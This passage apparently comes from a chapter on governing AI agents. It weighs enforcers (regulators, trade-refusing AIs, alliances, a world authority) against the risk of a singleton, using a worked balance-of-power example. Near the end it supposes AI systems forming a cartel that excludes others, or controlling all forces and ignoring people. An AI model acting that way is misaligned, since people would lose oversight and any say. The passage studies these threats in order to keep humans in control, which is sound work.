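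| Enforcer | How it stops a rule-breaker | Is it a singleton? |
|---|---|---|
| A national regulator | Fines owners or shuts down agents within its borders | No, because other states lie beyond its reach |
| AIs that refuse to trade with offenders | Deprive the offender of customers and suppliers | Only if they act as one body that nobody can defy |
| An alliance of states | Applies sanctions or force | Only if it becomes permanent and nobody can resist it |
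| A world authority that can disarm anyone | Uses force, or the threat of it | Yes |

An enforcer can be stronger than any single power without being stronger than all of them combined. Suppose ten powers each have 10 units of force and together fund an enforcer with 25. The enforcer can defeat any one or two of them, but not three acting together. A lone rule-breaker therefore has to obey it, but the powers can jointly overrule it if it abuses its position.

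This arrangement would fail if one member grew too strong. If one of the ten had 100 units, the enforcer would need more than 100 to control it, and the other nine, with 90 between them, could no longer resist the enforcer without that member's help. Punishment would also come too late if weapons were so powerful and easy to hide that a single agent could kill millions before anyone responded. The enforcer would have to inspect every data centre in advance, and an authority with that much access could probably control a great deal else.

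Dividing the work of enforcement could help. Foresight Institute recommends the United States Constitution as a model, because its drafters gave each official as little power as the job required and set institutions against one another. The chapter accepts the resulting delays in order to avoid tyranny. Sutton, by contrast, sees friction as a drawback of central authority, according to NUS. Delay is easier to accept in passing laws than in stopping agents that act within seconds, so a divided system might need automatic limits for emergencies and slower human review of whatever those limits stopped.

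Brin (2026) would leave as much enforcement as possible to rival AIs, with no central agency over them. He grants that flat systems may be less stable than hierarchies, although he considers them far more creative. The rivals would become a single authority, without an election, treaty or war, if they formed a cartel that could exclude anyone from the economy.

A singleton might form even without a formal agency. A set of rules that every agent upheld and nobody could change might qualify, like Bostrom's shared moral code. A short list of prohibitions that left most choices open would probably control too little to count.

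None of these arrangements protects humans unless humans have some power within it. If AI systems ran the forces of all ten powers and the enforcer, the balance between them could last for centuries without giving people any say. People would need to keep command of enough of those forces, or of the electricity and chips they depend on, that AI systems would be worse off if they ignored people.
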